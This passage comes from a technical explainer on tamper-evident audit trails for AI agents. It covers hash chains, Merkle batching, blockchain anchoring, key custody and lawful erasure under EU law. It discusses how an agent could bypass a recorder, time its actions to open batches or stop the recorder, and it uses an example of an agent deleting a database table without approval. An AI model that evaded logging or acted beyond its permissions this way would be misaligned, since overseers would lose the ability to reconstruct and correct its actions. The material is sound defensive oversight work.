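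The auditor still has to trust the processor's manufacturer and assume that nobody can break the isolation. The reviewed program may contain errors. The operator usually controls the disk as well, and can restore an old copy of the log without being detected unless there is an outside checkpoint. The operator can also switch off the recorder or block its messages, so the custodian still needs regular heartbeat messages to notice when the recorder goes silent.

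Attesting a recorder that only watches doesn't rule out bypass either, since the agent could act through another connection. Attesting the gateway and giving it the only database password would be more useful. The auditor would then have to confirm that the database accepts no other password.

An attested program can also faithfully record false information. Dai and colleagues built a harness that changed the output of a failed software test to show success before it reached the model or the log of the model's traffic, so that log contained the false result. The second log had also captured the test program's exit code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failed result to change. Attesting the program that logged the model's traffic would have made no difference, because it received the false text as ordinary input.

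### What the record can't show about the agent's reasons

If r5 is complete and true, and the server's log confirms it, the auditor knows that the agent deleted the table without approval, but not why. The agent may have relied on the internal page in r3 that described the table as unused. Someone may have planted an instruction on that page, or the agent may have misread the failed copy in r4 as a success.

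If the recorder stored the agent's explanation, the auditor can prove that the model produced those words. Dai and colleagues point out about their own second log that this doesn't make the words true. Similarly, Zhao notes that a person's approval doesn't show what they understood.

An investigator can get further by running the model again with the page removed or with the copy succeeding. If the agent stops deleting the table in most of those runs, the page or the failed copy probably mattered. The investigator would need the model's version and its full inputs, which a record of the command alone wouldn't contain. Even then, the model may choose differently from one run to the next, so the result would be evidence about what tends to influence it but wouldn't prove what caused this deletion.

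## What have logging systems built for agents been shown to detect?

Several developers have combined hash chains, Merkle trees and outside checkpoints into logging systems for AI agents, but most have published a design without testing whether it exposes tampering. In September 2026, Bindschaedler and colleagues ran such a test on their Agent Flight Recorder, the prototype with eight-field decision records.

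### How the Agent Flight Recorder works

The prototype is about 1,500 lines of Python. It captures each tool call and turns the record into a fixed sequence of bytes before hashing it. For this it uses deterministic CBOR, a binary format with strict rules for the order of fields and the form of numbers. Without such rules, two programs can write the same record with its fields in a different order and get different hashes, so an auditor could see a mismatch in a record that nobody had changed.

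The recorder stores the full contents separately and writes a short entry with a sequence number, the time, the tool's name, and hashes of the contents and of the previous entry. Only these entries go into the hash chain and the Merkle tree, so an auditor can check r5's place in the log without reading r5.

After a set number of entries, the recorder seals the batch by building a Merkle tree over it. It then combines the tree's root, M(t), with the value from the previous batch:

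R(t) = H(M(t) ‖ R(t−1))

The first batch has no predecessor, so the recorder uses 32 zero bytes instead. With batches of four, the example run would produce R(0), which covers r1 to r4, and R(1), which covers r5 to r8 as well as R(0). If the operator deleted the whole first batch, it couldn't pass off r5 to r8 as a complete log, because R(1) depends on the missing batch.

If the number of entries in a batch isn't a power of two, the prototype fills the tree by repeating the last entry, so a batch of r1, r2 and r3 has the same root as a batch of r1, r2, r3 and a second copy of r3. To detect the copy, the verifier has to check for repeated sequence numbers. Certificate logs avoid this by letting the two sides of the tree differ in size.

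A second program sends each R(t) to a public blockchain. There, a short contract (a program that runs on the blockchain) stores it with the batch number, a pointer to the previous value, the sender's address and the time. Engineers call this anchoring, because the operator can't later change the stored value. To check r5, an auditor takes three steps:

1. Hash r5's entry and use its inclusion proof to compute M(1).
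2. Combine M(1) with R(0) and compare the result with the R(1) on the blockchain.
3. Check that each value on the blockchain points to the one before it.

The auditor also has to know which contract and address belong to the recorder. If the operator anchors two versions of the same batch from one address, both remain visible, and Bindschaedler and colleagues treat the second as evidence of misbehaviour. They suggest operators publish the address in a signed statement. An operator that gave its insurer one address and a regulator another could still show each a different log until the two compared addresses.

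### Forty attacks on 10,000 records

For the test, Bindschaedler and colleagues generated a log of 10,000 events from a simulated agent that reads files, runs commands, queries databases and delegates tasks. They used four attacks: editing a record, deleting one, changing the order, and forking the log, which means continuing it in two different ways from a shared beginning. They tried each attack at ten positions, eight of them spread evenly through the log and the other two at the very end. They then repeated all 40 attacks on five versions of the system, each with one more layer than the last:

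| Version | Edits found | Deletions found | Reorderings found | Forks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Eight-field records | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With a hash chain | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| With sealed batches of 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| With anchoring | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The chain missed edits and deletions of the final record because no later record contained its hash. The 90% therefore counts nine positions out of ten and is a poor guide to how often a chain would work in practice. An intruder who always removed the latest record would never be detected, although one who picked records at random would hit the last one only once in 10,000 attempts.

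The 90% result also depended on the attacks being simple. An intruder who recomputed the later hashes would have evaded detection by the chain at all ten positions. Sealing batches let the verifier detect changes to the final record by comparing it with a hash stored when the batch closed, but an intruder with full control of the host could replace that hash too.

The log's size also helped, because its 10,000 records divided evenly into batches of 100, leaving no batch open. In a log of 10,001 records, the last one would have been in an open batch, protected only by the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that detecting the removal of a log's end after a takeover requires copies outside the host.

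To test forks, the researchers anchored one version of the log on a blockchain, made another with a separate recorder, and compared the second version's values with the anchored ones. None of the ten forks matched. A fork produces a split view, which an auditor can't detect from one version alone. However, any custodian that held the original values could have caught all ten. The result supports keeping checkpoints outside the operator's control, but it doesn't show that this requires a blockchain, because the researchers didn't test an alternative.

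The verifier raised no false alarms in the simulated runs, but those runs apparently didn't include crashes or dropped entries, which are a common cause of false alarms in real logs.

Another experiment tested how easily an investigator could find the relevant records. When the researchers searched the plain log for the policy check on a dangerous command, they got 79 matches, only one of them correct. Searching the policy field in the structured records returned only the correct one. For delegated actions, the plain search returned 13 matches, again with one correct. The researchers wrote both the incidents and the searches, and they compared their system with a plain log rather than a mature auditing product. Still, the result is plausible, and the eight fields may be more useful than the hashes for everyday investigations.

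### The overhead and the anchoring price

Bindschaedler and colleagues write that the full system "adds" about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. Their detailed results show that these are totals:

| Version | Median time per record | Time at the 99th percentile | Size per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20.3 microseconds | 30.7 microseconds | 272 bytes |
| Eight-field records | 6.0 microseconds | 10.0 microseconds | 476 bytes |
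| With a hash chain | 48.2 microseconds | 76.8 microseconds | 477 bytes |
| With sealed batches | 48.8 microseconds | 4.1 milliseconds | 512 bytes |
| With anchoring | 47.6 microseconds | 30.0 milliseconds | 512 bytes |

Compared with plain logging, the full system adds 27.3 microseconds and 240 bytes. Its binary format is faster than the plain log, so this comparison understates the time the hashes add. Compared with the same eight-field records without any protection, the full system adds 41.6 microseconds and only 36 bytes. About one record in a hundred takes much longer because the recorder has to build a tree and sign a blockchain transaction. Even 30 milliseconds is short compared with most tool calls, and a production system could do this work in the background.

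The researchers also replayed five real runs of a coding agent, with 38 events in total. The full system took about 14 microseconds longer per event than plain logging. The runs contained no approvals or delegations, so the replay didn't test the fields that matter most in r5.

Anchoring 100,000 records in batches of 100 costs an estimated $2.30 on a network that is cheaper than Ethereum but settles its transactions there. The estimate combines measured gas use with assumed prices. Gas is the unit in which Ethereum charges for computing work, and storing one value took an average of 91,800 gas over 100 transactions on a test network. Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed a gas price of 0.01 gwei on the cheaper network and 30 gwei on Ethereum itself. (A gwei is a billionth of an ether, Ethereum's currency.) They also assumed that one ether costs $2,500. The total is proportional to each assumed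 price.

| Records per batch | Time per batch at one record per second | Price on the cheaper network | Price on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

An intruder can rewrite records until the recorder anchors them, so the time each batch takes to fill matters. Bindschaedler and colleagues conclude that the $2.30 price makes it practical to keep this window under a minute. At one record per second, however, batches of 100 leave a window of 100 seconds. Batches of 50 would cut it to 50 seconds for $4.59, which is still very cheap.

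### What an agent could still get away with

The attacks came from a script, and no agent tried to find the recorder's weak points. An adaptive agent might wait until a new batch had just opened or look for a way to stop the recorder. In a short run, it would also have more time than the table shows. With batches of 100, all eight records of the example run would fit into an open batch, and an intruder who took over after r8 could rewrite them all unless the recorder also sealed a batch at the end of each run.

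A dishonest operator can also delay anchoring until it has decided what the log should contain. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that an outside party watch for late anchors. If the blockchain is unavailable, the agent keeps acting, and the unprotected part of the log grows until the connection returns.

The Flight Recorder also can't restore lost contents or reveal actions it never recorded, and the test covered neither.

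### Who holds the checkpoint in other systems?

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) presents an open-source system that packages each run as a signed archive, called a capsule. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a proxy that blocks an agent's tool calls unless a signed mandate allows them. After the July incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposed anchoring an agent's most important records on a blockchain. Microsoft's *ADR-0017* explains the design of the audit log in the company's Agent Governance Toolkit. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, proposes a common log format.

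| System | What it commits to | Who holds the checkpoint | Tests of tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovaFabric | Each whole run, in a Merkle log | The log's operator, with signatures from witnesses | Three kinds, all detected |
| Mandato | Each decision to allow, refuse or escalate a tool call | The operator, with an outside timestamp | None yet |
| Black box | Selected messages, approvals, tool calls and files | A blockchain | None |
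| Microsoft's toolkit | Every audit entry, in a hash chain | Nobody outside, unless the operator publishes it | None reported |
| Agent Audit Trail | Every record of a session, in a hash chain | Ideally a separate party with its own copy | None reported |

NovaFabric is the only one of the five with published tamper tests. They covered a changed field, a missing seal and an altered timestamp, and the verifier rejected all three. The tests didn't cover the deletion of a whole run or a split view, although the Merkle log and its witnesses should expose both. Seyedkazemi Ardebili warns that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false capsule.

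The most useful finding came from checking each capsule against a list of the kinds of evidence its task should have produced. In an earlier version of NovaFabric, the records of network calls, file changes and human approvals were empty in every real run, and the software reported no error. Another early version recorded no calls to the model. A seal on any of these capsules would still have been valid. In the example run, a fault like this would leave every approval field empty, so an auditor couldn't tell whether nobody had approved the deletion or the recorder had failed to capture the approval.

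After repairs, NovaFabric recorded all 130 expected model calls and all 430 expected calls through a common tool protocol. Its capsules still contained only 65% of the expected kinds of evidence on average, mainly because the system can't yet capture some kinds, such as programs that the agent starts from the command line. In a later test on many machines, the server reported 41,774 uploads as successful without writing any of them to its database index. The developers have since fixed this fault, but they couldn't repeat the test because they had already dismantled the machines.

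NovaFabric also never makes an agent wait for the recorder. If the local buffer is full, NovaFabric drops or summarizes events, and the capsule becomes a partial record. This is reasonable for debugging but bad for actions such as r5, where a gateway that blocks any action it can't record would be safer.

### Timestamps, selection and optional anchors

Mandato sends the Merkle roots of its log to a timestamp authority, which signs each root together with the current time to prove that it existed by then. But timestamp authorities don't normally check whether one root is consistent with the last, so an operator could obtain timestamps for two versions of a batch and later present whichever it preferred. It could also withhold the latest timestamps and show a shorter log. An auditor can prevent this by collecting each root soon after the operator creates it. Racioppi acknowledges that the operator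 can also suppress records before the next checkpoint, and suggests more frequent checkpoints or a second signer.

Racioppi's test plan is more ambitious than the Flight Recorder's in that it would test for omissions. It calls for interrupting the proxy, comparing its log with the calls that the tool servers received, and counting any call missing from the log as a defect. Researchers can't find omissions by tampering only with records that already exist.

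Brömme would anchor approvals, data transfers and other high-impact events immediately, and put routine messages into periodic batches. This saves money and limits how much the operator has to collect, but somebody has to decide in advance what counts as high-impact. r5 would probably qualify, but r3, in which the agent read an internal page, might not, even though that page could turn out to have caused the deletion.

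Microsoft's developers considered a blockchain and rejected it as too slow and complicated. They chose a plain hash chain, which they admit can't detect the replacement of the whole chain. A recorder can send its hashes in the background, which weakens the objection about speed, and the recipient doesn't have to be a blockchain. In a tutorial for the toolkit, Microsoft tells operators to publish the root for outside auditors, and its *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* defines a "commitment record" that outsiders can use to verify a session. *aiAuthZ* returns the latest hash on request so that the operator can store it elsewhere. In each case, the operator has to take the step that protects the log against its own administrators.

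Without that step, a log can pass the check even when entries are missing. *PerceptFence* (2026) describes a system that filters what an AI assistant can see on a shared screen, and acknowledges that the system's chain check accepts a log without its last entries, or even an empty one. The small open-source logger halo-record has the same weakness unless an outside party regularly stores the number of records and the latest hash. Zorz (2026) reports in *Halo-record* that the logger's developer, Brian Kuan, plans to fund the project by selling this service. A vendor that ran its own witness could not prove to customers that its log was complete.

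### A log format without the contents

The current version of the Agent Audit Trail draft, from August 2026, addresses several of these weaknesses. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, it requires a record before any action that changes an outside system. It recommends that a component separate from the agent write the records in more secure deployments, and that someone other than the agent's operator control an append-only copy. Sharif gives a compliance team as an example. A compliance team would help against a careless engineer or an intruder, but it usually works for the operator, so it offers little protection if the operator is dishonest.

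To protect privacy, the draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the records and permits only hashes of a tool's arguments. Its version of r5 would show that the agent had called a database tool, but not which table it deleted. The operator may keep the raw data in another system, which needs its own protection against loss.

The draft's rule for crashes could also help an intruder. Under the draft, if a session ends without a closing record, a monitoring system should add one and mark it as the result of a crash. An intruder could delete r5 to r8 and crash the host, and the monitoring system would then close the remaining trail of four records. The crash label would at least warn an auditor that something had gone wrong.

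Other proposals keep the records outside the operator's control from the start. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes a system in which the service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt, encrypts it for the agent's owner and publishes it in a log with witnesses. If another company ran the database server and used this system, the agent's operator couldn't suppress the receipt for the deletion. So far Figuera has measured only the speed of the cryptographic operations. *SCITT AI Agent Execution* (Emirdag, 2026) is a draft format for records that an independent custodian keeps.

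Hood (2026), in *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol*, proposes a log modelled on Certificate Transparency. Its required entries cover only identity events, such as an agent's creation, suspension and retirement, so an auditor could learn that the agent in the example was active, but not what it did to the bookings table. The platform that issues the identities also runs the log, and Hood leaves the rules for witnesses to a later version.

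### Do any of these systems use erasure codes?

One search of research preprints found no agent logging system that stores erasure-coded fragments of its records. The search didn't cover commercial products or news reports, so such a system may exist.

The closest match was *AgentMark* (2026), but it uses a code for a different purpose, to identify which deployment produced a log. It spreads an eight-bit identifying number over an agent's decisions as a watermark. In tests, the researchers removed steps from logs at random and tried to recover the number from the remaining steps. Combining the remaining steps from several runs gives the decoder more data. But the code restores only the identifying number, so it could not recover the contents of r5.

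The other systems preserve the contents in more familiar ways. NovaFabric can use cloud storage that refuses to overwrite or delete files for a set period. Sharif recommends a second full copy. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it to the operator and its business partners to agree on where to keep the contents. Large cloud storage services often use erasure codes internally, but these mainly protect against failed disks. An administrator with permission to delete a file can remove it and all its fragments with one command.

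Agent developers may have little reason to use erasure coding, because the records are so small. A NovaFabric capsule averaged 76 kilobytes for a whole run. To survive the loss of any two custodians, developers could store three full copies, which would take 228 kilobytes, or four coded fragments, any two of which restore the run, which would take 152. Saving 76 kilobytes per run hardly justifies the extra software.

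Developers could test repair by deleting records from a running agent's log and asking the custodians to restore them, whether the custodians hold copies or fragments. Neither the Flight Recorder's evaluation nor NovaFabric's includes such a test.

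## Who should hold the keys, and how can a record be lawfully erased?

A custodian may return a perfect copy of r5 that nobody can read, because the recorder encrypted it and somebody has since lost the key. If a thief has the signing key, the auditor may receive a false trail with valid signatures. A design that combines the methods described so far needs five kinds of key, counting the passwords and access tokens for storage:

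| Key | What a thief can do | What its loss destroys | Where to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial logging secret, k(1) | Forge the tag on any record since r1 | The ability to check the tags | With the auditor, offline |
| Checkpoint signing key | Sign checkpoints for a false version of the log | Nothing old, but the log can't issue checkpoints until it has a new key | In a hardware module, run separately from the recorder and the storage |
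| Witness key | Countersign false checkpoints in that witness's name | Nothing old, but auditors have one witness fewer | With that witness |
| Record encryption keys | Read the records | The contents of those records, in every copy | In a key service that the storage administrators can't reach |
| Storage credentials | Delete or overwrite whatever the credentials allow | Usually nothing, since the storage provider can issue new ones | With the recorder if they can only add records, otherwise with someone else |

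If the operator loses a signing key, auditors can still check old checkpoints with the public key, and the operator can create a new key to sign new ones. A backup of the signing key would mostly give thieves another target. Losing an encryption key is much worse, because the records become unreadable no matter how many custodians hold copies. Encryption keys therefore need backups, although each backup makes lawful erasure harder.

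An agent is most likely to come across the storage credentials, since the recorder uses them constantly. Those credentials should let the recorder add records but not delete or overwrite them, to avoid overly broad access like the PocketOS agent's.

### Separate administrators

In the August 2026 release of *BioFirewall*, the system that screens genome designs, one administrator controls both the log and the program that verifies it. The administrator can cut the log short, or rewrite it from any point and recompute the hashes, and the verifier will accept the result. The administrator could also replace the verifier with one that accepts any log.

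The system also signs a "passport" for each design it has screened. By default, the software creates a development key at installation and keeps it in the same process as the screening program, so anyone with access to that process can sign a passport. Each passport signed with this key is marked in its signed text as coming from a development key. A recipient can therefore recognise and refuse it, but whoever deploys the system is responsible for that check.

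The paper acknowledges this and lists what a real deployment would need, none of which the release implements. The key should be outside the screening process, in a hardware module or a managed secrets store, and a separate service should do the signing. Whoever verifies the passports should be unable to sign them, and the deployer needs a written procedure for replacing and revoking keys.

The same separation makes sense for an audit trail. No single person should be able to change the stored records, sign a new checkpoint and get rid of the custodian's old checkpoint, because hiding r5 without leaving evidence requires all three.

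Separate accounts don't guarantee separate control. If one member of the IT staff can reset the passwords of both the storage administrator and the signing administrator, that person effectively controls both accounts. The same is true of whoever owns the company's cloud account. A small company may not have enough staff to separate these roles, in which case it would have to rely on an outside custodian.

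### Hardware modules and shared keys

A hardware security module creates a key and signs with it on request, but never releases it. An intruder who takes over the computer connected to the module can't copy the key, but can have the module sign false checkpoints for as long as they control that computer.

A signing service can limit the damage by storing the last checkpoint it signed and refusing to sign any new one that doesn't extend it, as a witness does. This works only if the intruder can't reset the stored checkpoint. Evolving keys need extra care because some modules can export encrypted backups, which may preserve a key the recorder has erased.

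The operator can also divide a key among several people. The line from the earlier coding example works here too:

f(x) = 3 + 5x (modulo 11)

In this example, the secret key is 3, and 5 is a random number that nobody keeps. Four people receive the values 8, 2, 7 and 1. The first two can restore the key by calculating 2 × 8 − 2 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 11. A single share reveals nothing about the key, because every possible key from 0 to 10 has a line that passes through the first person's 8.

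But if they restore the key whenever they want to sign something, whoever does the calculation can copy it. Threshold signing avoids this by combining partial signatures instead of shares. Suppose a signature is the key multiplied by a number computed from the checkpoint, and for this checkpoint the number is 4. The correct signature is 3 × 4 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 1. The holders can produce it without restoring the key:

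| Who | Calculation | Result (modulo 11) |
|---|---|---|
| First holder | 8 × 4 = 32 | 10 |
| Second holder | 2 × 4 = 8 | 8 |
| Whoever combines them | 2 × 10 − 8 = 12 | 1 |

In this toy version, anyone could divide the signature by 4 and find the key. Real schemes replace the multiplication with an operation that nobody can feasibly reverse.

If the operator, the auditor and a custodian each hold a share of the signing key and any two can sign, the operator can't sign a false checkpoint alone, and the log can continue if one share is lost. But the auditor and custodian have to check each checkpoint before they sign, because a custodian that signs whatever it receives adds almost no protection.

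Witnesses seem a better choice than threshold signing for the same job. A threshold signature often doesn't show which holders took part, so if two of them sign a false checkpoint, the auditor may be unable to tell whom to blame. Separate witness signatures take a little more space but identify each signer. Threshold signing is more useful inside one organisation, for example to stop any one employee from signing alone.

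### Rotation and recovery after a theft

Rotation means replacing a key on a schedule so that a stolen key affects less of the trail. The operator can sign the new public key with the old signing key and record the change in the log. The operator must keep the old public keys so that auditors can still check old checkpoints. The logging secret is easier to rotate because the auditor and the recorder can agree on a new k(1) for every run.

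Rotation doesn't undo a theft, because a thief with last year's key can sign a checkpoint today and put last year's date on it. Recovery therefore depends on knowing which checkpoints existed before the theft:

1. The operator stops using the key and tells the auditors, custodians and witnesses.
2. They find the latest checkpoint that an outside party already held before the earliest possible time of the break-in.
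3. From then on, auditors accept the old key's signature only on that checkpoint and on earlier ones consistent with it.
4. The operator creates a new key on a clean machine and starts a new log, whose first record contains the last trusted root.
5. Before anyone relies on records written after that checkpoint, an auditor compares them with outside records, such as the database server's log.

DigiCert named a last trusted checkpoint in the same way when it couldn't rule out the theft of its CT2 key.

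Auditors also need to know when a key is no longer valid. Racioppi's proxy, Mandato, stops allowing calls if its list of withdrawn mandates is older than a set limit. Verification software could likewise refuse to run if its list of revoked keys is too old. Such a refusal is easier to accept in an audit than in an agent's gateway, because an audit can usually wait an hour for a fresh list.

These steps don't help if somebody steals an encryption key. The thief may already have copied the encrypted records, and the operator can't change the key on those copies.

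### Where to anchor a checkpoint

Each place where an operator might anchor a checkpoint requires the auditor to trust somebody:

| Place | What the auditor has to trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Signed digest sent to a counterparty, such as a customer or insurer | The counterparty keeps it and doesn't collude with the operator | The operator can send someone else a different digest |
| Timestamp authority | The authority gives the true time and protects its key | It doesn't check whether one root extends the last |
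| Transparency log with witnesses | Enough of the witnesses are honest | Witness networks are still immature |
| Write-once storage | Whoever administers the storage leaves the lock on | The operator often administers it |
| Public blockchain | The network keeps running and doesn't reverse old entries | Fees, and outages that delay new anchors |

A signed digest is the simplest option, since it is only a short message, and it probably deserves more attention than it gets. Because the operator signed it, the counterparty can't have invented it. Two counterparties can expose a split view by comparing their digests. The date is less certain, since the auditor has only the counterparty's word for when the digest arrived.

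A timestamp authority provides better evidence of the date. Racioppi plans to use qualified timestamps, which come from providers that meet EU requirements, because EU law presumes that the data they cover are intact. Some authorities also chain their timestamps together and publish the latest hash, for example in a newspaper, so that even they can't insert a timestamp with a false date.

Bindschaedler and colleagues compare several of these options and consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits. They say a transparency log or a timestamp authority may be better for two parties who have already agreed on an auditor. They recommend a public blockchain for disputes between parties who haven't agreed on anyone neutral. Their comparison is based on analysis rather than experiments.

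They argue that a blockchain is the only option that doesn't require the parties to agree in advance on whose infrastructure to trust. This is partly true, but the parties still have to know which contract and address belong to the recorder. Many of the cheaper networks also rely on a single operator to put transactions in order, and that operator could hold back an anchor. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that users can get around this by sending the transaction directly to the main network.

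Most operators can guess who might dispute their audit trail. If an operator sends the same signed checkpoint to its main customer and its insurer and gets an outside timestamp for it, a blockchain adds fairly little. A blockchain helps most when an agent deals with companies its operator has never heard of.

### What EU law requires, and from when

The EU AI Act has rules on keeping logs for AI systems it classes as high-risk. It distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. The operator in the example is the deployer and may also be the provider.

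The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor its use. The article sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. These include the times of each use, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The law therefore requires operators of those systems to log personal data.

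Providers must keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers.

Article 12 doesn't mention hashes, signatures or outside copies, so a log that the operator could freely edit might satisfy it. Many agents also fall outside these rules. An agent that screens job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but one that frees space on a database server probably wouldn't.

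The rules were originally due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed linking the date to the availability of standards and other support, with a delay of at most 16 months. The EU then amended the Act in 2026 and chose fixed dates instead. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the logging and retention duties apply from:

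- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment;
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices.

As of December 2026, none of these three articles applies yet. Systems already on the market when the rules take effect will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, regardless of design changes.

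The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives the lack of standards as one reason for the delay. By then, the standards bodies had published only one of the official standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, so operators still have no official standard for logging.

### When somebody asks for erasure

datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* describes the six-month minimum as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, pulls in the other direction. It requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than necessary, and it gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances.

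Suppose the failed copy in r4 produced an error message containing a customer's name and email address, and the customer asks the operator to erase them. If the agent is a high-risk system and the run took place two months ago, it isn't obvious which law takes priority, because each defers to the other. The GDPR makes an exception for data that a legal obligation requires the organisation to keep. The full wording of *Article 26* requires six months of retention "unless provided otherwise" in other law, and it specifically mentions data protection law.

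An operator in this position needs legal advice, but it can make the conflict much smaller by erasing only the name and address. The auditor needs to know that the agent tried to copy the table and failed, but usually not whose booking caused the error. The GDPR also has an exception for data needed in legal claims, so a dispute about the deleted table could justify keeping some records longer than six months.

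Keeping such data out of the trail is easier still. Racioppi's design replaces sensitive arguments with hash commitments, so the operator can later prove what an argument was without storing it in every record. Someone still has to keep the original value if it might be needed later.

### An erasure that doesn't look like tampering

Removing r4 from the trail would break the chain just as an intruder's deletion would. The operator can avoid this by encrypting each record's contents with a separate key and building the chain and the Merkle tree from hashes. If the operator then destroys r4's key, nobody can read the record, but its hash stays in place and every proof still works. *aiAuthZ* similarly erases old contents and keeps their hashes.

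A missing key could also be the result of carelessness or an attempt to hide something, so the operator has to document the erasure:

1. A privacy officer checks the request and confirms that no investigation needs the data.
2. The recorder adds a deletion entry, r9, which gives r4's position and hash, the legal reason and the person who approved the erasure. It doesn't repeat the customer's data.
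3. The officer signs the entry, and the recorder sends a checkpoint that covers it to the custodian.
4. The key service destroys r4's key.
5. The recorder adds another entry to confirm this.

The system records an erasure before carrying it out, as it does with a dangerous command. If the system crashes after the third step, the trail contains a record of the unfinished erasure, and the key service can repeat the last steps because destroying a key twice does no harm.

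The auditor can then interpret what is left of a record:

| What the auditor finds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The hash and a valid deletion entry, but no key | Authorised erasure |
| The hash, but no key and no deletion entry | Loss or tampering |
| The hash, a deletion entry and a working key | Unfinished erasure |
| A hash that doesn't fit the outside checkpoint | Tampering with the trail |

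This also lets a dishonest operator destroy r5's key and claim that a customer asked for the deletion. If only the operator's staff sign deletion entries, the auditor can't disprove that claim. Requiring a second signature from someone outside, such as the auditor or an independent data protection officer, would make the claim much harder to fake. The checkpoints also help because they show whether the deletion entry was in the trail before the auditor first asked for r5.

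Bindschaedler and colleagues' design hashes each record's unencrypted contents, so after the key is destroyed, someone could still use the hash to confirm a guess at the customer's name. As in a cryptographic commitment, the recorder should add a random string to the record before hashing it, and encrypt the string along with the record. Destroying the key then makes both the record and the string unreadable.

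Using one key per record can also erase too much. Removing an email address from r4 would erase all eight fields, including the policy check and the approval. The recorder could instead encrypt and hash each field separately, which would require more keys but leave the auditor with most of the record.

### Why deleting a derived key erases nothing

The Agent Flight Recorder doesn't store a separate key for each record. Instead, it computes all its encryption keys from one master secret, using a standard function called HKDF that turns a key and a label into a new key. With batches of four, r4 is in batch 0, and the recorder computes its key in two steps:

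E(0) = HKDF(master, batch 0)

e(4) = HKDF(E(0), r4's identifier)

This makes it easy to disclose selected records. An auditor investigating three records out of a thousand receives only three keys and can't derive any others from them. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that this protection depends on cooperation. If a court orders the operator to hand over E(0), the recipient can read the whole batch.

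For erasure, the same arrangement causes trouble. HKDF always gives the same output for the same input, so a deleted key is easy to compute again:

| What the operator destroys | Who can still read r4 | Other records that become unreadable |
|---|---|---|
| e(4) | Anyone with E(0) or the master secret | None |
| e(4) and E(0) | Anyone with the master secret | None, as long as the master secret survives |
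| e(4), E(0) and the master secret | Nobody | All of them, unless the operator saved their keys first |

Bindschaedler and colleagues explain that the operator has to destroy or re-wrap the batch's key material, because deleting a record's own key isn't enough. By their formulas, this has to include the master secret, since anyone who has it can recompute E(0). To erase only r4, the operator would first save e(1), e(2) and e(3) for the rest of the batch and E(1) for the next batch. It would re-wrap these saved keys by encrypting them with a new random key, then destroy the old keys and the master secret.

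A tree of keys simplifies this. Suppose the master secret produces one key for r1 to r4 and another for r5 to r8, each of those produces two more, and so on down to the individual records. To erase r4, the operator keeps the key for r3, the single key for r1 and r2, and the single key for r5 to r8, then destroys r4's key and every key above it. The three remaining keys are in the same positions as the hashes in r4's inclusion proof, so in a log of a million records, the first erasure leaves only about 20 keys to store.

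It may be simplest to give each decision record an independent random key and keep the keys in a table. A million 32-byte keys take up 32 megabytes. The operator can then erase r4 by deleting one row, provided that it also deals with the table's backups. For example, it could encrypt the table with a key that changes every month, so that destroying an old monthly key makes all the backups from that month unreadable.

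The log's evolving keys are a poor source of encryption keys. Schneier and Kelsey's encryption keys all derive from k(1), so to erase r4, the auditor would have to destroy k(1) and lose the ability to check the tags. If the recorder uses unrelated secrets for encryption and tagging, the auditor can erase r4 and keep k(1).

Destroying a key may not count as erasure in law. Bindschaedler and colleagues say this depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining metadata can be linked to a person. Their log leaves each tool's name and the time of the call unencrypted, which may be enough to identify somebody in a small company. The encrypted contents also remain in storage, and somebody might read them if the encryption ever fails, so it is worth deleting them too where possible.

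### Deletion by an agreed rule

An operator that deletes old records on a schedule can prove that it followed the schedule. Crosby and Wallach call this safe deletion, and it uses the same flags as their proof that a selection of records is complete.

Suppose the operator and the auditor agree before the run that the operator may delete any record after six months unless it describes an action on the bookings table. Only r4 and r5 are flagged as records that must be kept. Six months later, the operator deletes the other six records and keeps r4, r5 and the four unflagged hashes n(1–2), n(3), n(6) and n(7–8). If an auditor asks for r7, the operator presents n(7–8) with a proof that it belongs to the tree. Because n(7–8) has no flag, the auditor can tell that neither r7 nor r8 had to be kept. If the operator had deleted r5, there would be no unflagged hash to present in its place.

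Each hash can also include the latest date beneath it, so that the auditor can check that the operator waited six months.

Once r7 is erased, the operator can no longer prove anything about a checkpoint issued just after r7, because that proof needs n(7). Auditors therefore have to check such checkpoints before the records are erased. Crosby and Wallach say this may be as simple as having clients regularly request a proof that connects their checkpoint to a later, long-lived one.

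The rule itself needs careful design. This one lets the operator delete r3, which records the agent reading that the table was unused and might explain the whole incident. If a compromised recorder left the flag off r5, the operator could also delete that record six months later without breaking the rule.

The operator can't change the flags afterwards, so safe deletion suits a retention schedule but is awkward for the customer's request, which nobody could have predicted when the recorder wrote r4. Destroying a key works better for such requests, and an operator could easily use both methods.

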